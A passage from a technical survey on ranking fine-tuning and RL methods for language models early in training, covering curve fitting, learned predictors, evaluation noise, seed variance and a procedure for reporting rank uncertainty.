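Prediction can therefore keep slow starters from being dropped when the predictor was trained on finished runs of similar ones. For a new fine-tuning method, such runs often won't exist. A predictor trained on methods that level off early could forecast the same for a method that keeps improving, and the team would drop it with more confidence than it would have had without the forecast.

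### When to cut, and what to keep

Delaying the first cut protects slow starters without requiring any prediction of later scores. The next table uses the same 16 candidates, with the pool halved each time training doubles, and varies when the first cut is made. The last two columns show what happens to the slow starter when five or nine of its rivals have the faster curve.

| First cut | Total compute | Fully trained | Five fast rivals | Nine fast rivals |
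|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 48 | 1 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 2 units | 80 | 2 | Kept | Dropped |
| 4 units | 128 | 4 | Kept | Kept |
| 8 units | 192 | 8 | Kept | Kept |
| None | 256 | 16 | Kept | Kept |

With five fast rivals, moving the first cut from 1 to 2 units is enough to keep the slow starter in. It still ranks only sixth at that point, but the later cut leaves eight places instead of four. With nine fast rivals, the team has to delay the first cut until the curves have crossed. A later first cut helps both because the scores are more informative and because more candidates survive to each later stage.

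How long to wait before dropping a method depends on the candidates. Very early scores are good enough to remove clear failures, such as runs that have become unstable or that score far below the starting model. Choosing between plausible methods should wait until each has had time to get past any slow phase its design makes likely. For instance, in RL with rare successes, a flat average score is weak evidence about later performance. The dip at epoch 50 is a reason not to base the choice on any single checkpoint. Averaging scores over several checkpoints, as Lin and colleagues did, reduces the effect of chance but, like averaging weights, underrates a method that is improving quickly.

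A team can also keep some candidates that the ranking would drop. If half of the 16 candidates are versions of one fast-starting algorithm, they can fill all eight places after the first cut. Reserving a place for the best version of each algorithm prevents this, because the team then compares versions of a slow-starting algorithm with one another first.

Random reserves, which are dropped candidates picked at random and trained to the end anyway, protect against surprises. If the team keeps two of the eight candidates dropped at the first cut as reserves, total compute rises from 48 to 78 units. If the best candidate was among those eight, the chance of saving it is only 25%. Moving the first cut to 2 units would probably protect more slow starters for almost the same compute. But reserves also show how dropped candidates would have finished, which the team could not otherwise learn. Showing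 that early cuts are safe takes many reserves. Even if 20 of them all finished behind the winner, the true share of dropped candidates that would have beaten it could still be as high as one in seven.

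## Can a curve fitted to early scores predict the final order?

A team with no finished runs of similar methods can still extrapolate each candidate's curve. It fits a formula to the scores so far, predicts the score at the planned end of training, and ranks the candidates by that prediction. If the predictions are accurate, a method that starts slowly but finishes with a high score will still rank high. For image classifiers, Städeli and colleagues found that fitting a curve to each run separately helped little. The results for RL on language models are more encouraging, and the most extensive come from Khatri and colleagues.

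### ScaleRL and its formula

Khatri and colleagues developed the RL recipe ScaleRL through more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments and published it in October 2025. It combines existing techniques, such as having the model keep writing answers while training continues and dropping problems from later passes once the model solves them at least 90% of the time. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems whose answers a program can check.

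Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They fitted the S-shaped curve from the first section to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

As before, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which a method has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. Reaching 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10% if B is 1, and 9 times as much if B is 2. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warmup, so learning-rate decay doesn't account for any difference between early and late scores.

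To fit the curve, they paired each ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid up to 40,000 GPU-hours. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

The curve fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems in most runs. The pass rate climbs almost linearly during this period, and less stable recipes can flatten too soon or depart from the S-shape. The cutoff is a rule of thumb. A later cutoff left too few scores to fit, and an earlier one often added noise.

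The cutoff removes a large share of the data from short runs. The first round of comparisons lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, with a score about every 150 GPU-hours. After the cutoff, 13 to 17 scores remain to estimate A, B and C_mid.

### Settings that lost an early lead

Two changes to ScaleRL slowed training at first but led to higher scores later. One raised the answer length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, and the other raised the batch size from 768 to 2,048. The table gives the fitted values, and the last column follows from the formula.

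| Setting | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Share of total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 70% |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 12% |
| Larger batch | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 15% |

In a comparison at 4,000 GPU-hours, both of the better settings would have been far behind. For any starting pass rate below 50%, the fitted curves cross only after about 20,000 GPU-hours, five times the length of the first-round runs.

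The ceilings differ by 0.035. Three runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error. The difference is larger than that margin, but not by much, and the margin is based only on runs of the standard recipe. These reversals also occur between settings of one recipe.

They also compared a whole recipe, ScaleRL, with versions of four published ones, including DeepSeek's GRPO and the recipe behind MiniMax-M1. They conclude that a method can look better on a small compute budget but be worse on a large one. When they trained each recipe for longer, the scores of stable recipes, such as ScaleRL and MiniMax's, stayed close to the forecasts.

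GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The fitted curve can't forecast such a breakdown because it only rises towards its ceiling, so a team that ranks methods by extrapolated scores has to monitor stability separately. The share of answers that hit the length limit gave some warning. At a batch size of 768, training typically became unstable when that share reached 10% to 15%, and performance did not recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

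### How much was left to predict

Khatri and colleagues tested the forecasts by fitting a curve to the first part of each run and then continuing the run. They used the first 8,000 of 16,000 GPU-hours for standard ScaleRL and for variants that each undid one design choice, the first 50,000 of 100,000 for the longest run, and the first 16,000 of 45,000 for Llama-4 Scout, a larger model. The later scores stayed close to the forecasts in all of these runs.

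But the fitted values show that the runs had made most of their gains before the forecast began:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to | Share of gain at end of fit | Share at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| Longest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |

The forecasts only had to predict the last 5% to 8% of the total gain, which is a few percentage points at most. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to keep paying for a long run, but they provide little evidence about forecasts for a method that has barely started to improve.

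Even over this easier stretch, the choice of formula mattered. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here has the form R = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant. When fitted to the longest run's pass rates from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. The pass rate levels off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with either starting point.

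Far above C_mid, the S-shaped curve reduces to a power law, so the two formulas are nearly the same. The power law can't describe the earlier part of the run, so it gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late scores, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The comparison slightly favours the S-shaped curve, because the search for its ceiling stopped at 0.80 and could not have returned 1.0.

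An appendix reports fits to four different ranges of data from the longest run. The ceiling stayed between 0.645 and 0.655, and B between 1.56 and 1.70. Every range extended to at least 50,000 GPU-hours, more than four times C_mid, so these fits show that the starting point hardly matters in a stable run, but not how early the range can end without changing the result.

These experiments mostly test the accuracy of individual curves rather than the final order. The variants that each undid one design choice had ceilings within the margin of error, so they had no clear order by ceiling to predict. The best test of order is the run with longer answers, where a curve fitted to the first half of its budget correctly forecast that it would rise above the standard run.

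A ranking by ceiling can also depend on the rest of the recipe. In the first round, replacing the DAPO loss (a variant of the GRPO loss) with the CISPO loss raised the ceiling substantially. Within the complete ScaleRL recipe, the two losses had similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. Even a perfect extrapolation of the first-round curves would not have predicted this.

### Why late-improving methods are hardest to extrapolate

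Suppose methods P and Q both start at R₀ = 0.20 and have B = 1.5. P has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Q has a ceiling of 0.65 and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours. P leads by 0.35 to 0.25 at 1,000 GPU-hours, the curves cross near 5,500, and Q leads by 0.60 to 0.495 at 16,000.

A team that knew these values at 1,000 GPU-hours would keep Q. The difficulty is estimating them from Q's early scores. When C is far below C_mid, the term (C_mid / C)^B is much larger than 1, so the formula simplifies to

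gain ≈ (A − R₀)(C / C_mid)^B

The ceiling and the midpoint now affect the gain only through the ratio (A − R₀) / C_mid^B. A high ceiling with a late midpoint gives the same early scores as a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint. For example, a method with a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 3,053 has the same ratio as Q. The table includes this lookalike:

| GPU-hours | P | Q | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
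| 500 | 0.2784 | 0.2190 | 0.2187 |
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| 2,000 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.304 |
| 4,000 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.380 |
| 8,000 | 0.487 | 0.532 | 0.443 |
| 16,000 | 0.495 | 0.600 | 0.477 |

At 500 GPU-hours, the scores of Q and the lookalike differ by about 0.0004. With 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, chance variation alone can give each score a standard error of about 0.003, about eight times the difference. At 1,000 GPU-hours, the difference is still no larger than that error. Yet Q finishes ten points ahead of P, and the lookalike finishes two points behind P. The early scores therefore can't determine which method to keep.

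By 2,000 GPU-hours, the gap between Q and the lookalike is 0.014, which a team could detect if it knew B. But the team has to estimate B from the same scores, and a different value of B can make the gap look smaller.

P is much easier to extrapolate because it has made half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours and nearly three quarters by 2,000. At any given point in training, a fast method's scores give more information about its ceiling than a slow method's do. Extrapolation is therefore least reliable for slow methods, which are the ones it is meant to keep from being underrated.

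The same problem would have affected the run with longer answers. At 4,000 GPU-hours, when the first-round comparisons ended, that run was at about a third of its C_mid, a stage Q reaches at 1,400 GPU-hours. For some methods, the curve is even less informative. When success is so rare that the score stays near zero, as in the programming puzzles that Sun and colleagues used, the curve contains almost no information about a later rise.

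### Fitting the first 30% of a run

Tan and colleagues fitted a similar S-shaped curve to the first 30% of training steps in RL runs on mathematics. The curve closely matched the rest of each run for five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They report an R² of 0.995 at every size, meaning the curve accounts for 99.5% of the variation in scores.

These runs had probably passed their midpoints by the time they were 30% complete. The fitted midpoints lie between about 3,600 and 5,900 training problems, and the full training set has over 50,000. If a run goes through the set once, its first 30% covers about 15,000 problems, at least two and a half times the midpoint. Like the ScaleRL forecasts, this forecast covers the part of the curve where improvement is slowing.

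A high R² also doesn't establish the ceiling. The main formula in the same study is a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log L = −k log C + E

L is the error rate, C is compute, and k and E depend on the size of the model. This line also fits the runs with an R² above 0.99, but it implies that the error rate would keep falling towards zero, whereas the S-shaped curve levels off above zero. Two formulas with very different long-run forecasts can therefore fit the same scores almost equally well.

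Tan and colleagues used only one algorithm, GRPO, so they did not test whether the fits predict the final order of different methods. But in some of their comparisons one setup overtook another, and these could serve as such a test. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model gets through more steps. In experiments with 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem, large groups overtook small ones as compute increased.

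In principle, the straight-line formula can forecast a crossing, because two lines with different slopes meet where log C = (E₁ − E₂) / (k₁ − k₂). But when the slopes are similar, a small error in either changes the predicted crossing by a large factor. A useful test would take the runs with different group sizes, fit the formula to the first 30% of each run, and check whether it predicts which one finishes best.

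### Borrowing the shape from a smaller model

Early scores would be more informative if the team already knew the shape of the curve. With C_mid and B known, only the ceiling is left to estimate:

A = R₀ + (R − R₀)(1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

For Q, the last factor is about 24 at 500 GPU-hours, 9 at 1,000 and 4 at 2,000, so a measurement error of 0.003 in the score becomes an error of 0.07, 0.03 or 0.01 in the ceiling. The error at 1,000 GPU-hours is small enough to distinguish Q's ceiling of 0.65 from the lookalike's 0.50. Without the known shape, Q and the lookalike are almost indistinguishable at 1,000 GPU-hours.

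Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, used this approach in pretraining. They divided each loss curve by its final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves of models with very different sizes then nearly coincided, provided that three things matched. These were the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and a quantity τ that describes how long the optimizer's updates continue to influence the weights:

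τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

A τ of 0.1 means that the weights are roughly an average of the updates from the last tenth of the run.

One method chooses a setting for a large model by training each candidate part of the way. It takes the shape of the loss curve from small models, then finds the final loss that makes the candidate's partial curve best match that shape. It picks the candidate with the lowest predicted loss. Because the shape includes the effect of learning-rate decay, the method can correct for a schedule that has not finished.

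The test used models with 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters, each trained with a range of weight-decay settings. The shapes of the loss curves came from a formula fitted to models with 111 million parameters. After 30% of training for the smaller model and 10% for the larger, the setting with the best predicted final loss was practically as good as the true best. Choosing the setting with the best current loss worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller.

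This experiment comes closer to testing the final order than the RL fits do. Bergsma and colleagues measured regret, the final loss of the chosen setting minus that of the best one. They also compared forecasts directly with current scores. But they checked only the top choice, not the full ranking, and the main test covers two sets of runs that vary one pretraining setting.

They also avoided some crossings by adjusting weight decay to keep τ constant as they varied the batch size. The candidates then kept their order, and the best batch size was already clear after about 25% of training. When they left weight decay alone, τ changed with the batch size and the curves crossed. Some misranking therefore comes from changing τ along with the setting being compared.

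Nobody has shown that the curve's shape carries over as well in fine-tuning. In the ScaleRL experiments, C_mid rose from 2,542 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model to 4,242 for Llama-4 Scout, and B fell from 1.92 to 1.65. The midpoints that Tan and colleagues fitted show no clear trend with model size. A small model may also be unable to learn a task that a large one learns slowly, in which case its curve is no use for predicting the large model's.

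### Learning from finished runs

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict final scores without fitting a curve to each candidate. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with LoRA over 1,300 times, using different datasets and training settings. They also gave each candidate a trial run of 100 steps. They then trained a model built from decision trees to predict final MMLU accuracy from 24 measurements. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and ten describe the trial run, such as how fast and steadily the loss falls.

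The table shows results on 370 held-out test runs. The error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The last column is a rough conversion from the correlation between predicted and actual scores, assuming both follow bell curves.

| Predictor | Error, percentage points | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the early loss | 7.43 | 0.90 | 14% |
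| Trial-run measurements only | 3.38 | 0.99 | 5% |
| Dataset measurements only | 3.50 | 0.99 | 5% |
| Both together | 1.47 | 0.99 | 5% |

The combined predictor estimates final scores far more accurately than early-stop extrapolation (the straight line in the first row), but its advantage in ranking candidates is smaller. The straight line already puts about six in seven pairs in the right order because the candidates' final scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, judging from the reported errors and R² values.

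Even the best predictor often misorders candidates with close scores. If its errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it misorders about 17% of pairs whose true scores differ by two points and about 32% of pairs whose true scores differ by one. *TuneAhead* reports score errors and correlations in its main results, but no rank correlation or regret.

A screening test gives some information about the top of the ranking. The predictor selected runs for full training if their predicted accuracy exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it kept 96% of the runs whose actual accuracy exceeded 50%. With a threshold of 70%, which only 2.9% of runs exceeded, it kept 84% of those runs, so it would have discarded about one in six of the best runs.

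Like the learned predictors for successive halving, this predictor also needs many finished runs of the same kind. For two other base models, the researchers trained new predictors on 400 and 450 runs, and the errors rose to 5.02 and 3.75 points. All the runs used LoRA, so the training data didn't show how other fine-tuning algorithms develop. Doubling the trial run to 200 steps hardly improved accuracy on the main model, but 100 steps may still be too few for a method that improves late.

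### Tasks that reveal their outcome late

Three of the same researchers offer an explanation of why short trial runs work better on some tasks than on others. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

expected error after compute c = fixed part + reducible part

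The fixed part, which can come from unreliable labels, for example, remains however long the trial run lasts. The reducible part shrinks as training reveals more about the outcome. They argue that, under certain assumptions, it can't shrink faster than a power law, K / c^α, where K and α depend on the task and the optimizer.

The exponent α determines how much a longer trial run helps. Halving the reducible part of the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is twice as much if α is 1 and 16 times if α is 0.25. The paper recommends continuing a trial run until the reduction in error is no longer worth the extra compute.

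The researchers estimated how quickly uncertainty shrinks by fine-tuning models 1,500 times for each task and trial length, with different seeds, and measuring how much the results varied. On SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, nearly all the useful information was available after a few steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, uncertainty fell slowly, training often went through long plateaus, and short trial runs gave unstable predictions.

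This supports waiting longer before comparing methods on reasoning tasks. It doesn't show how often early rankings on those tasks are wrong, because the experiments measured variation between repeated runs, not the order of competing methods. The same uncertainty is more likely to make an early ranking wrong when two methods finish one point apart than when they finish ten points apart.

The mathematical argument also assumes that training has entered a regular phase in which noise gradually averages out. The paper acknowledges that early training can include abrupt changes that no single decay law describes. A method that stays flat and then improves suddenly may therefore violate the assumption when the team most needs a forecast.

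### Is it too early to extrapolate?

The ScaleRL formula suggests checking whether each doubling of compute raises the score by more or less than the previous one. The gains grow while a method is well below its midpoint, C_mid, and shrink once it is well above it, because the curve is steepest at C_mid when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

P gains 0.072 between 500 and 1,000 GPU-hours, another 0.072 by 2,000 and 0.045 by 4,000. Q gains 0.031, 0.068 and 0.107 over the same intervals. At 2,000 GPU-hours, Q is ten points behind, but its gain per doubling of GPU-hours has more than doubled while P's has stopped growing. That is a good reason to keep training Q, but it isn't evidence that Q will win, because the lookalike's gains are still growing too.

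A team can also report every ceiling that fits the scores about equally well, not just the best one. The grid search that Khatri and colleagues used already calculates the error for each candidate ceiling, so this takes almost no extra compute. At 1,000 GPU-hours, Q's range would include both 0.50 and 0.65. If two methods' forecasts for the planned end of training overlap across such ranges, the fitted curves cannot yet rank them, and the team needs to train both for longer.

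## Which scores and how many repetitions does an early comparison need?

Early rankings and fitted curves are no more reliable than the scores they are based on. A scoring rule can hide progress a method has already made. Chance can also produce a lead that would disappear with different test questions or a second training run.

### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, its chance of solving the problem is that probability raised to the tenth power.

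| Per-step accuracy | Full success | Expected solutions in 200 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 70 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the full success rate only from 0.001 to 0.028, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.32. A method that steadily improves per-step accuracy will therefore seem to improve late when scored on full success.

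The method with the better steps still solves more problems on average, but this kind of scoring can shrink the gap enough for chance to decide the order. If one method gets each step right with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6, a test of 200 ten-step problems puts the better one ahead about 63% of the time and ties them about 31% of the time. If a program can mark each step separately, the average over all 2,000 steps almost always gives the right order.

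Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a similar weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of the correct answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question while accuracy stays at zero, because some wrong answer is still slightly more likely.

In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter model on questions about the gender of people in various occupations. When the correct answer was "female", accuracy stayed close to zero throughout training. They also recorded the correct answer's average rank among all the tokens the model could have produced, where a lower number is better. This rank got worse until about step 85,000, improved until about step 100,000, and then got worse again. Average rank favoured a checkpoint near step 100,000, while accuracy could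 not separate the checkpoints. Much of the change that accuracy missed was a decline, so a score stuck at zero does not indicate that it will rise later.

### Graded scores

Graded scores show progress before the answer is fully right. They include average rank, partial credit and the probability that the model gives to a reference answer.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a score based on that probability called bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They used models with 150 million parameters, pretrained on 25 text collections, to predict the ranking of models with about 1 billion parameters trained on the same collections. The table shows the percentage of model pairs ranked correctly.

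| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 |

The small models solved almost none of the mathematics problems, so ranking them by problems solved was about as good as chance. Using bits per byte improved the agreement between small and larger models' rankings on 90% of the benchmarks. But the agreement measure uses the same score at both sizes, so the 90.0 for MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in larger ones. It doesn't show that the small models predicted which larger model would solve the most problems.

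That gap matters more in fine-tuning, where methods can change how a model words its answers. A model taught to reason at length may assign a lower probability to a short reference answer while solving more problems. Validation loss, another graded score, was a poor guide in the DPO experiments. Partial credit can also mislead, as it did on the harder puzzles that Sun and colleagues' model never solved.

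A graded score may also track something trivial, such as length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and rejected any measure of behaviour that rose and fell with the length of the output. For example, they could not use the number of sentences as a count of reasoning steps, because it was nearly the same as the number of words divided by 12.

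The safest use of a graded score is to justify training a method for longer when its main score is still flat. Before using a graded score to drop methods, a team should check on finished runs that it ranks methods in the same order as the final target score.

### Test questions

Suppose two methods score 0.30 and 0.34, each on its own set of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference is

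√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 200) = 0.047

The lead of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error. Even if the lead is real, a test of this size would rank the better method lower about one time in five. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 1,090 questions per method. The team would need about 2,130 questions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level.

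Scoring both methods on the same questions reduces the noise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Suppose that both methods solve 42 of 200 shared questions, the first alone solves 18, and the second alone solves 26. The scores are still 0.30 and 0.34, but only the 44 questions on which the methods differ count against the comparison:

√((0.09 + 0.13 − 0.04²) / 200) = 0.033

About 550 shared questions would bring this down to 0.02. The example uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compares many pairs of language models. If a model's accuracy is p, the per-question variance of the difference between two models on shared questions is usually close to p(1 − p), about half the variance with separate question sets.

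### Sampled answers

A model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. With N questions and K answers to each, the squared standard error is

(V_question + V_answer / K) / N

V_question is the variance due to the choice of questions, and V_answer is the variance between answers to the same question. More answers reduce only V_answer, but Wang found that V_answer is usually larger. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, a typical comparison with separate questions and single answers can detect differences as small as about 11 percentage points. Using the same questions lowers this limit to 8 points, and also averaging many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

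On a small test, a score based on one sampled answer per question can mislead. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, and most on two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions, where one question is worth about 3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations. When they re-evaluated several models that other teams had trained with RL, the gains fell within the normal variation of the starting model's score.

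*What Broke & Why* describes the same problem in choosing a checkpoint. One checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two factual-question datasets when tested on about 36 questions from each, but 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 from each. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

A training curve can be smooth and still be affected by question noise. Every point normally comes from the same questions, so if those happen to favour one method, they favour it at every checkpoint.

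### Training seeds

Even a perfect test measures only the model that one training run produced. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one SFT configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The models always gave their most likely answer, so the differences came from training. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. With this much variation, a method truly 4 points better would finish behind in about a quarter of single-run comparisons, no matter how many questions the test had.

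The number of seeds that each method needs is roughly

n = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With a σ of 5 points, *What Broke & Why* calculates 16 seeds for a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

Some fine-tuning is less noisy. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three search-based question-answering methods with five seeds each, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained programming models with RL on three seeds per setting. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tasks. The last column applies the formula to a 2-point difference.

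| Experiment | Standard deviation, points | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Greek reasoning, SFT | 4.4 | 76 |
| Textual entailment (whether one text follows from another) | 4.3 | 72 |
| Search, 125-question test | 2.2–2.8 | 19–31 |
| Search, average of all tests | 0.7–0.8 | 2–3 |
| Programming, RL, 7 billion parameters | 0.7–1.0 | 2–4 |

Part of this spread comes from the test itself, which helps explain why the 125-question test was so much noisier than the average. The formula underestimates the number of seeds needed when its answer is small. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ, and for the Greek models its 95% interval is about 2 to 28 points. One of those three runs partly failed, omitting the requested answer line on 41% of questions, so the variation between runs may be better described as occasional failures than as steady noise.

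In the programming experiments, the settings ranked in the same order across seeds for models with 7 billion parameters. In the search experiments, one RL method beat another on every seed, by an average of 2.4 points, but tied with an SFT method.

Other RL comparisons are less stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. Rewarding accuracy gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 on three seeds, and rewarding faithful reasoning gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. With only one seed per objective, six of the nine possible pairs would have favoured rewarding faithful reasoning, two would have favoured rewarding accuracy, and one would have been a tie.

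The noise also affects measures of harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of one fine-tuned model could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

### Averaging scores over checkpoints

Scores also move between neighbouring checkpoints of the same run. Heineman and colleagues use this movement to judge whether a benchmark is suitable for comparisons:

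signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints / their mean score

Signal is measured across a group of models trained with similar compute, and noise is measured from single runs. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted how often small models ranked pairs of larger ones correctly, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise alone did. More questions didn't always help. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 2.6 points over the full test.

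The ratio is a limited guide for fine-tuning because one very poor candidate can inflate it, just as clear failures can inflate a rank correlation. Heineman and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more movement between a run's checkpoints varied more between seeds, so this movement can help in choosing a benchmark. But it can't replace σ in the seed formula, because a run that went wrong early can have a very steady score.

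Averaging the scores of several checkpoints, not their weights, removes some of the noise. On the mean score across 30 tasks, doing this for both small and larger models raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3%. More relevant to early comparisons, smoothing the score curves of the 1-billion-parameter models brought their ranking during training closer to the final ranking at almost every step. These runs compare pretraining data, not fine-tuning methods.

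In one example from Wang, two training runs that started from the same checkpoint differed by 1.7 standard errors on 500 shared software tasks when each model had one attempt per task. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This is strong evidence that one run was ahead of the other, but not that its method would do better again with a new seed.

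Averaging scores causes the same kind of lag as averaging weights. If a method gains one point per checkpoint, the average of its last five scores is two points below its current level, while the average for a rival that has levelled off matches its current level. Fitting a straight line to the five scores and taking its value at the last checkpoint avoids this lag as long as the improvement is steady. If the noise is independent between checkpoints, the fitted value's error is about 77% of a single score's, compared with 45% for the plain average.

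### Why the top scorer is overrated

The candidate with the highest score usually has both above-average ability and above-average luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much its score overstates its ability when the test questions are fresh:

overstatement = (1 − h²) s κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty). If real differences and noise each have a standard deviation of 3 points, s is 4.2 and h² is 0.5. The highest-scoring of ten candidates will then appear 6.5 points better than the average candidate, but only half of that lead is real.

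Unequal tuning can distort a comparison. Suppose a team tries twenty settings of one method and five of an equally good one, and the scores vary only because of noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The first method's best score will then be about 2 points higher on average.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the leading scores on public leaderboards are inflated by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the top two of 173 entries both scored 79.2%, which is about 0.9 points too high by their estimate. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

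In a test of the correction on 14 benchmarks, the leader was chosen on half of the tasks and scored again on the other half. Its original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and its corrected score by 0.73. A team comparing fine-tuning methods can instead use the leader's score on the second half, which isn't biased by the selection because those questions played no part in it.

If a team only wants to know how good the chosen model is, testing it on fresh questions is enough. To make a claim about the training method, the team also needs to repeat the training with fresh seeds, because the winning run may have had a lucky seed.

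### A reporting procedure

Measuring early scores more precisely doesn't stop one method from overtaking another later. If a late-improving method is still behind, testing with more questions and seeds makes a team more confident in the wrong choice. A report should therefore show how the scores were changing as well as how certain the ranking was.

Intervals on ranks express the certainty of a ranking better than error bars on individual scores, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) builds these intervals from pairwise comparisons. If two of six methods are clearly better than a given method and one is clearly worse, its rank lies between 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues instead resample the tasks and use the range of ranks that each model takes. On SWE-bench Verified, the 80% intervals for the top two models both ran from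 first to sixth place. A comparison of training methods should resample seeds as well as questions.

A team can combine these practices as follows:

1. Before training, write down the comparison point, the main score, the smallest difference that matters and the evaluation settings. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose 16.7-point gain became a 23.6-point loss when the evaluation let it reason before answering.
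2. Repeat one method with several seeds to estimate σ, then decide how many seeds each method needs. Try the same number of settings for every method.
3. Score all methods on the same questions at every checkpoint, with several answers to each question, and keep the results for individual questions.
4. Publish the whole curve for every seed, including failed runs. Show a graded score beside the main one, and mark the comparison point.
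5. Give an interval for each method's rank at that point. If the intervals of two methods overlap heavily, report them as unresolved and keep both in training where the budget allows.
6. Score the chosen model again on unused questions, and repeat its training with new seeds before claiming that its method is better.

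## Does the score after one training stage predict the result after the next?

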